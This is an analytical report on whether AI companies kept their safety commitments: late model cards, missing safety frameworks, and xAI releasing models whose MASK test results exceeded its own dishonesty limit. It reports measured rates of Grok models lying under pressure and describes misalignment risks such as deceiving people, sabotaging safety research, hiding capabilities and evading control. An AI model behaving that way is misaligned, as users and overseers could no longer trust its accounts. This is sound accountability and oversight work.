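The word "spirit" is a sensible concession. Google has consistently said that it assessed the risks before the release. Paragraph I adds that signers "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when outside tests are appropriate. It also does not entitle UK AISI to early access. The text mentions evaluations by a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. In the replies that Fortune and TIME reported, Google did not disclose whether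 the American institute had tested the model.

It is less clear how complete Google's own assessment was on 25 March. The April card said that the evaluations "were held prior to release". The May version dropped those words, but this may mean little, since by then the card covered two models with different release dates. Google also said that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets an alert below the critical level and assumes that if a model stays below the alert, its successors will not reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests.

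A developer that works this way can release a new model before it has finished testing that model for dangerous abilities, and still claim to have assessed the risk beforehand. The approach has merit because a company that updates its models every few weeks can't easily repeat every test each time. It worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro in that the later tests found the model had not reached any critical level. But the method assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so it protects least against a sudden jump. Google has not published the dates of the individual tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many it had run on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself by 25 March.

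The timing of the outside tests also matters because Google's own testing for chemical risks was limited. In the May card, Google acknowledged that its staff did not run open-ended assessments of these risks, in which experts judge the model's answers to questions about the steps toward a weapon. Its staff used multiple-choice questions instead. The outside testers also covered chemistry, but if they received the model only after the launch, as UK AISI did, part of the assessment was still undone when the public got access. Google has not said when the three named organizations began.

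The case under paragraph VIII is stronger. Signers promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. A company can comply by saying that no government was involved, but it has to give some answer. Google did not answer Fortune's direct question in April, mentioned unnamed testers at the end of that month, and identified them only in August, to a magazine, after parliamentarians had complained. Google could argue that paragraph VIII, too, has no deadline, or that it requires only a general description of the company's practice, not a list for every model. The second argument has some force. But it is hard to say that a company is explaining something while it declines to answer questions about it, so "breach" is a defensible word for those five months.

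The White House commitments of 2023, which apply to new public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, are more demanding about the content of reports. According to the passage Nolan and Kahn quote, reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", among them tests for dangerous capabilities, so far as a company can responsibly publish them. The card of 16 April had no results from such tests. Google is unlikely to have considered them too sensitive, because it published them 12 days later. By this wording, the first card was incomplete and the second largely corrected that. These commitments also set no deadline, which again makes a breach difficult to prove.

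Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices for several years, changed his mind about the charge. He first objected that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment, since neither the Seoul nor the White House text requires a report on the day of release. He added that Google was at worst third-best among the companies at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. A supporter of the letter then pointed him to PauseAI's two clauses and to Google's admission about UK AISI. Stein-Perlman apologized for criticizing the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied over Gemini 2.5. He also wondered whether he just did not care much about these particular commitments.

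He was uninterested because he thought most of the danger came from what a company does with a model internally, before any customer sees it, which would make the release date a poor basis for a reporting rule. Requiring a report on launch day may also lead staff to rush the tests if the company will not delay the launch, much as OpenAI's testers felt rushed over GPT-4o. A deadline of a month after release might produce better reports. But Google had not promised a report within a month, and the letter's supporters were less concerned about the delay itself than about what it implied, that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release.

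Perhaps the most troubling part for the safer-hands claim is how little it would have taken to publish the report on time. Google maintained that it had already done the tests before the release. It could have written up the results in time or delayed the launch by three weeks, but it did neither. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a Western leader being willing to give up months. Google might reply that it saw no danger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and would act differently if it did. Outsiders could judge that reply better if they had the test results before the launch.

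### Whether an experimental release counts

Google's main explanation for the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was that the model was an experimental release. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather users' reactions and improve it. She said Google would publish a card when it launched the finished product, and that it had already carried out safety tests.

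It can be reasonable to delay a safety report on an unfinished model, because the report can go out of date within weeks and a few thousand willing users may find faults that the developer's own testers would miss. If Google had released the model only to such a group, few people would have objected to a later report.

But days before Doshi spoke, Google had widened the release to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", as TIME reported. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this to a carmaker selling a vehicle and asking drivers to send feedback when the brakes fail.

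The model cards weaken Google's explanation further. In April the company published a card for the "Preview", as though the model had moved past its experimental stage, but the card's performance figures came from the experimental model of 25 March. In May, when a new version appeared, Google added a footnote renaming the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The two labels therefore referred to the same model, which already existed in March, when Google published no card for it.

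The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so its definitions do not settle the matter. The parliamentarians proposed the obvious reading, that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". Someone seeking help with a cyberattack can get it as easily from an experimental model as from a finished one. If a label could postpone a company's duties, any developer could call its newest model experimental for as long as it was the most powerful one available, which is when a report is most useful.

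Google does not need the label to defend itself on the wording of its promises. The promise to report publicly does not depend on deployment, and the company insists that it kept the promise to assess risks before deployment. Doshi's explanation responds instead to the complaint that Google departed from the industry's custom of publishing a report with each major model, and it fails to rebut that complaint.

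### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

The letter's signatories worried that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards agreed at Seoul, but OpenAI had already been late a few weeks earlier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives 2 February 2025 as the launch date of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports on its findings. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but published its safety report 22 days after the launch, the same delay as Google's. Its case on the wording of the commitments is also much the same as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. The amount of public criticism each company received is therefore a poor guide to how badly it behaved.

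OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without promising a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Georgetown Law lists GPT-4.1 as launched "before publishing its safety report", which implies that one followed, but Kahn and Nolan reported at the time that OpenAI had no plan to publish one.

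OpenAI's argument has merit, because the Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the comparison Google published in May, using the developers' own figures, GPT-4.1 answered 66.3% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, against 83.3% for o3 and 84% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the commitments, in which case the missing report was not a breach. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the level that would have blocked a release. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model had come closer to that level.

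xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, although it presented the model as its most advanced. The company had not joined the White House commitments but had signed the ones at Seoul. Its representatives did not respond when Fortune asked whether a report existed or would appear, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

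Grok's behaviour that month made the question more pressing. An earlier version had praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologized. After Grok 4 came out, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this, changed the model's standing instructions and published the changes. xAI responded quickly and openly, but only after users had found the fault, and a safety report is supposed to deal with faults that users cannot find, or should not have to find, themselves.

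xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, but TIME still counted the report as missing on 29 August. Even if xAI published the card on 20 August, it took roughly twice as long as Google or OpenAI had taken with their late reports. In the meantime, it gave the public no reason for the delay and no indication that a report was coming. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so neither xAI nor the other labs can clearly be found in breach. But the difference in their conduct is evidence against the uniform version of the safer-hands claim, in which any Western lab counts as safer hands.

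A report published on time can still lack detail. In April 2025, critics complained that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short and sparse as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later complaints, such as those about Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and the missing risk levels for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, concern whether a company followed its own framework.

The late reports of 2025 are weak evidence of how the same companies report on their models in late 2026, partly because the law has changed. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can penalize a company that misses the deadline.

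## Safety frameworks published late or not at all

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the joint promises to check because, unlike the promise to report on new models, it had a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Eight of the twenty signers had not published one by the end of 2025. xAI published one the day the summit opened, but it applied to none of the company's existing models.

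### xAI's draft and the missed date in May

xAI (2025) met the deadline with an eight-page *Risk Management Framework*, marked as a draft and dated 10 February. The company expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development". That excluded every version of Grok then in use. It also excluded Grok 4, the flagship model that xAI released in July, because xAI later gave the start of Grok 4's training as around September 2024.

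The most serious gap in xAI's draft was the missing thresholds. At Seoul, signers had promised to state the level at which a risk would become intolerable without safeguards. The draft listed six tests in a table, covering knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but gave each limit as "X%" with an example beside it. xAI wrote that it intended to choose the tests and set the limits in a future version.

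The example limits were strict. For a test of practical virology, xAI suggested a maximum score of 15%, when expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. Under the draft's rule, safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the stated limits, so adopting the example would have required xAI to make Grok worse at answering virology questions than models already on the market. But xAI left the limits blank, so the rule had no effect.

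The draft also had little on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. xAI acknowledged that its plans for this risk were "not yet fully developed". Signers had promised to explain how they would identify and implement safeguards, but xAI mostly listed ones it might use. It made firmer commitments to have its own staff and qualified outsiders try to defeat Grok's safeguards, and to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm.

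xAI planned to release an updated version "within three months". The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the date had passed. xAI had not acknowledged this on its official channels, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. Both Wiggers and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline*, wrote that xAI had released the draft at the AI Seoul Summit in February. The Seoul summit had taken place in May 2024, and the February summit was in Paris, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) correctly has it. The error hides the fact that xAI had had almost nine months to write the document.

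The press reported the missed deadline as 10 May, three months after the date on the draft. xAI also posted a copy with the same wording dated 20 February, which could move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date as well.

xAI had written only that it "planned" to publish an update, so missing the date was a lapse but not clearly a breach. But xAI can fairly be said to have breached the Seoul commitments, because it had promised to publish a framework with thresholds by the Paris summit and instead published a document that expressly postponed the thresholds.

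### The full version and its successors

xAI published the full framework on 20 August 2025, 102 days after the first of the two possible dates. It covered current models and set two numerical conditions for releasing them. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty. The framework also listed critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on the supply of materials, and described filters that would stop Grok from giving detailed help with them. xAI had identified these steps with outside specialists, including the research organizations SecureBio and RAND.

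The full version was weaker than the draft in other ways. xAI kept most of the draft's tests for dangerous knowledge but set no limit on any of the scores, and it removed the rule that had tied the adequacy of safeguards to those scores. It also dropped its promise to have outsiders attack the safeguards. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but in the full version it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. xAI also changed "would" to "may" in its commitment to shut down a system that had become too dangerous to run.

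Zach Stein-Perlman called the framework "profoundly unserious" in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Among other objections, he did not believe xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a government. xAI had offered no evidence for this, such as an outside audit. Stein-Perlman is a severe critic of the company, but a comparison of the two documents supports his view that xAI had used the extra months badly.

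xAI's next version is dated 30 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. A large developer that publishes no framework, or does not follow its own, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the law, though only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but xAI had a revised document ready before the legal deadline, after missing its voluntary one by months. xAI kept both numerical conditions and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, where earlier versions had started at 100 deaths.

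The latest version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and is stricter than before in several respects. xAI now commits to continue developing a model, and to release it, only if it judges the risks acceptable. It will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and must guard against theft by state-sponsored hackers, among others. In 2025 the company relied on Grok's basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. It now treats cyberattacks as a core risk and adds filters and monitoring.

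xAI's June 2026 framework names no test and gives no numerical limit. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without listing them, although the European code calls for measurable tiers. xAI may well have unpublished figures, but outsiders again cannot tell what result would stop a release, as in February 2025.

### The twenty signers

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the same number METR had counted in March. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later, which leaves eight signers without a published framework.

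METR also checked each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development or release. The last column of the table shows how many of the nine METR found in each framework.

| Signer | Home | Signed | First framework | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | December 2023 | 9 |
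| Google | United States | May 2024 | May 2024 | 9 |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 8 |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | By March 2025 | 7 |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, full version August 2025 | 6 |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | By March 2025 | 5 |
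| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 4 |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 9 |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 5 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
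| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | |

A company could publish a framework and still not keep its promise. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Nvidia, Cohere and Naver, although the Seoul text requires thresholds of some kind. Cohere's framework also has no conditions for halting development or release. METR's count records whether an element is present, not how good it is, so xAI gets credit for thresholds that it says it "may utilize".

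Two of the eight companies without a framework had published something related. METR notes that IBM summarized its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on users' own devices. These companies might answer that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and that theirs are not among the most capable. That is a reasonable response to fears that an IBM model could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't excuse the missing document. The promise to publish had no such exception, and each company knew what kind of models it made when it signed. For the signers of May 2024, a missing framework is among the clearest breaches in the record. The last four signers have a better excuse for missing the deadline, since the UK government added them to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

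The evidence for 2026 is thinner. METR's page still gave the number as twelve in June, but its text dated from December, so a newer framework could be missing from it. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and Z.ai a D-. An F is the expected grade for a company with no framework. The D- is harder to interpret because Z.ai had received the same grade in December 2025, when the institute reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risk. The index does not grade the other six companies.

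### The Midas Project's review

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) published a review of whether each of the first 16 signers had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise in the Seoul text. It also gave letter grades for the quality of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, for how the company carried it out.

Ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every component. They included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not. Six companies received an F, and six original signers were missing from METR's list. No company scored higher than Anthropic, which received a B-. The reviewers found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several with addressing the dangers that worry specialists most, such as help with biological weapons and AI that deceives its developers.

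The letter grades depend on one campaigning organization's judgement of what makes a good policy, and another reviewer could easily move a company up or down a grade. The finding that ten companies fell short is more reliable, because readers can check each framework against the Seoul text. It also corrects the impression given by METR's count, since most of the first signers had published something by the deadline but only six had published everything they promised.

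### Western and Chinese signers

Ten of the 13 signers from North America and Europe had published a framework by December 2025, and none of the three from China had. This looks like good evidence for the comparative version of the safer-hands claim, because for once companies on both sides had made the same promise by the same date.

Chance alone does not easily explain the difference. If the ten publishers had been picked at random from these 16 companies, all three Chinese companies would have been left out in about one draw in 28. But the result is fragile. If one of the three, Z.ai, had also published a framework, the remaining gap, or a wider one, would occur by chance in about one draw in five.

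A more serious problem is that the signers are not a fair sample of either country's industry. Companies chose whether to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, did not. Two of the three Chinese signers joined three days before the deadline. Most of the Western companies that published frameworks are very large and have staff to write them, while the much smaller Inflection and Mistral published nothing, so size may explain part of the apparent national difference. Chinese developers also have separate domestic AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul text according to a Carnegie article that METR lists. A Chinese company may have put its effort into those.

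The count weakens the safer-hands claim somewhat more when the claim is applied to every Western lab, because that includes Mistral, which has no framework, and xAI, which had no thresholds until August 2025.

### Whether lateness matters

A developer that releases a new model without a framework has not decided, publicly and in advance, which abilities would require stronger safeguards or what result would stop the release. The Seoul text requires developers to judge before a release whether the remaining risk is below their thresholds, and a developer that has set no thresholds cannot do this. xAI therefore had no proper way to keep this part of its promise when it released Grok 4 in July 2025.

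The gap mattered in Grok 4's case. In the model card it published in August, xAI reported strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so the model's safety depended on its safeguards. According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the card also included a finding by UK AISI that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. xAI removed that passage within two days without announcing the change. Stein-Perlman wrote that the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. If he is right, the public had access for about six weeks to the kind of ability that safety frameworks are meant to catch.

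Publishing a framework late also lets a developer choose its limits after seeing the results. xAI published its framework and Grok 4's results on the same day. It reported that the model answered 0% or 1% of harmful questions, well below the new limit of 5%. The limit may be sensible, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company would have chosen it if Grok 4 had done worse. The honesty limit is less open to this suspicion because xAI had suggested the same figure in its February draft.

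One can reply that a serious framework published late is better than an empty one published on time, and there is much truth in this. xAI's draft met the deadline but restricted no existing model. A summit encourages companies to have something to show, whereas a company that takes a few more months to consult biologists and try out its tests may write rules it can follow. The delay also does little harm if the company releases no more powerful model in the meantime.

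That reply only partly helps xAI, because the company did not hold Grok 4 back and the document it published in August was not strong. About a week after publication, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. By the time he wrote, the model had stopped complying. The Information reported that xAI had violated the new policy almost immediately by releasing another model, Grok Code Fast 1.

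The Midas Project has since become more doubtful about frameworks in general, including those published on time. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the companies grade their own work against standards they wrote themselves, that these standards are largely inadequate, and that the commitments tend not to hold when they conflict with releasing a model. If that is right, a framework's publication date matters much less than what the company does at its next launch. But if the company has no framework by then, outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

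## Releases said to have broken the developer's own framework

In August and September 2025, xAI released two models whose published test results exceeded a limit in its own safety framework. Claims that Google and OpenAI broke their frameworks are harder to settle because they depend on disputed wording or unpublished test results. Most of these accusations come from The Midas Project, which also accuses Anthropic of writing weaker rules for legal compliance than the ones it presents to the public.

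### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 made the release of a model conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions, co-written by xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks, that measures whether a model lies under pressure. A tester first gives the model an incentive to lie. To take an invented example, the tester might instruct it to act as a company's press officer and then ask about a product recall the company wants to hide. The tester then asks about the same facts in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie. A score of 50% therefore means that the model lied in half of these tests, not that it lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

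Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, lied on 71.9% of the questions. xAI did not mention its limit in the card. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns for the time being, because it intended the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It suggested that the result was partly due to safety training, which had taught the model to answer any request that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited, and a request to mislead somebody often shows no such intent.

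But the framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI said earlier in the same card that it ran these tests because people could also use the model for general chat. The Midas Project argues that models that act on their own carry, if anything, a greater risk of loss of control. A programmer can check a chatbot's answer to a question, but after leaving an AI agent to write and test software for an hour, relies heavily on the agent's account of what it did.

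xAI could have tried another defence. At the end of its framework it wrote that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with strong hacking abilities that it might give to trusted defenders. xAI did not invoke this passage for Grok Code Fast 1 or claim that the benefits were worth the risk. A limit that a company can set aside whenever it expects enough benefit would in any case be a weak one.

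Grok Code Fast 1 may not have been especially dangerous, since it scored below Grok 4 on every test of knowledge or skill useful for weapons and cyberattacks. But Microsoft, which offered the model to its cloud customers, ran its own evaluations and found it less safe than the other models the company had evaluated and offered in the same way.

The Midas Project's article omits another release above the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports dishonesty rates of 47% when the model reasons before it answers and 63% when it skips the reasoning to save time. xAI found that adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, so the faster mode still exceeded the limit. xAI had written in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users, but the card is inconsistent about whether it did so here. In one passage xAI wrote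 that it had given Grok 4 Fast such an instruction, and in another that the instructions in use contained nothing explicit about deception. It advised developers who especially needed truthful answers to add an instruction themselves.

The Midas Project also cites Grok 4.1 Thinking, released in November, for "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49% as the rate of dishonesty, so the model passed by one percentage point. On 1,000 questions, chance can move such a result by about three points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish this model from one that lied 51% of the time. However, xAI's rule included no safety margin, and the release complied with it.

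xAI's other release condition, the 5% limit on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, has a gap in its wording. For Grok 4.1, xAI's filter missed 3% of such requests in biology and none in chemistry, but when testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the share it answered could be lower. xAI had not specified whether its limit covers disguised requests, although someone who wants a weapon is the person most likely to disguise one. It also admitted an error in its previous model cards, where a broader test of harmful requests had used only English prompts. In six languages, Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of them.

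Both conditions still applied in April 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a much lower dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK, which xAI thought might be due to better instruction-following. It gave no figure for the version of the model in which several copies work together, because the test interferes with each copy's instructions. xAI therefore published no evidence that this version met the condition on honesty.

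| Model | Date of card | Dishonest answers on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |
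| Grok 4.20, several agents | 7 April 2026 | Not reported |

xAI clearly breached its framework by releasing Grok Code Fast 1 and the quicker mode of Grok 4 Fast. Outsiders can be sure of this only because xAI published both the limit and the results. A company with a vaguer rule could have released the same models without anyone being able to prove a breach. xAI made its own rule vaguer in June 2026 by removing the numerical limit. The company still tests for honesty, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on a version of the test called "MASK-Rectified".

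### What SB 53 requires and who enforces it

Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported xAI's first breach the week California's governor signed SB 53, and advised the company to heed the new law. Both releases above the limit came before the law took effect in January 2026, so xAI could not be fined under it for either one.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks but largely lets them decide what those frameworks contain. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A company can therefore make compliance easier and reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

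The law is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. xAI reproduces the definition in its December framework: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident has to involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
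- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, assault or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million depending on how serious the violation is. The Midas Project can therefore accuse a company of breaking the law but can't sue it for doing so. The Midas Project put Anthropic's annual revenue at close to $20 billion in early 2026, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

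California has not publicly tested any of the accusations, as far as the press accounts show. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the accusations of February and September 2026, mentions no investigation, lawsuit or fine. An attorney general can investigate without announcing it, but so far the public has only the accusations and the companies' answers. California is the only American state with such a duty in force, and a similar law in New York takes effect at the start of 2027.

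### Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework, as The Midas Project quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

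The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the upgrade. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited evaluations of the previous one.

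The two scores probably overstate how much the upgrade added, because Deep Think spends more time on each question than Gemini 3 Pro does. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer, but The Midas Project does not give one. Still, Google's rule covers performance as well as new abilities, and a gain anywhere near this size would be hard to call immaterial.

It is less clear that Google broke the rule. The passage that The Midas Project quotes commits Google to evaluate an upgraded model, but the group asked whether Google had published the results. If the spokesperson's second answer is true, Google may have done what it promised and left outsiders with no way to check. The second answer does weaken the first, since a company that thought the old evaluations sufficient would have had less reason to run new ones, though a cautious developer might well run them anyway.

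The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later is only suggestive evidence about the model underlying Deep Think, because a company can upgrade an old model while it finishes a new one. If The Midas Project's inference is correct, Google would have given a false answer about its own product and might have violated SB 53, which requires a report on a new frontier model by the day of its deployment. Either would be more serious than a missing evaluation. Google could resolve most of this by disclosing which model Deep Think used that week and when Google ran the additional tests.

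Google used a similar defence in March 2025, when it relied partly on tests of Gemini 2.0 to support the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have been right about the risk both times, but it asked the public to accept older results in place of results for the model they were using.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below "Critical", the highest. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Such safeguards are supposed to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding the model's capabilities (Fortune, 2026). A filter that stops criminals from using a model for hacking does not address this danger, because the model could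 behave this way without anyone asking it to do harm.

According to The Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

OpenAI denied breaking any rule. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for a model with a high cyber rating only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long stretches. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing process and had not demonstrated this ability.

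OpenAI's reading rests on the sensible idea that, to do serious damage on its own, a model must be able both to break into a system and to carry out a long plan. If it cannot follow a plan for long, its hacking skill is less of a threat, although a human criminal could still use it.

According to The Midas Project, however, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. A poor test can easily miss an ability that a model has, so the lack of a positive result was weak support for leaving out a safeguard. A cautious developer would assume that the model might have the ability until it had a better test, but OpenAI acted as if the model lacked it.

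The timing also counts against OpenAI, which explained its reading in the report that accompanied the model, after it knew the model's rating and had decided to release it. Readers of the framework had no earlier notice that the safeguards depended on two conditions. If OpenAI had corrected the wording some months before, critics could have argued that the rule was too lax, but would have had little basis for alleging a breach.

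Two outside readers, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar principle would favour the critics here. But a safety framework is not a contract with the public, and it is uncertain how a Californian court would read one. As The Midas Project points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. The charge is therefore serious, but it is weaker than the one against xAI because it depends on a disputed reading, whereas xAI's rule was numerical.

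### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's safety and security practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI undertakes to assess every new model in each category and assign it a tier from one to three. The tier determines which safeguards the company has to apply.

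OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for all three had no section for any of the four categories and did not mention the tiers. On this basis, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking California's law at least three times that year.

The company replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said it invested heavily in evaluating new risks and shared its findings in its system cards and frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

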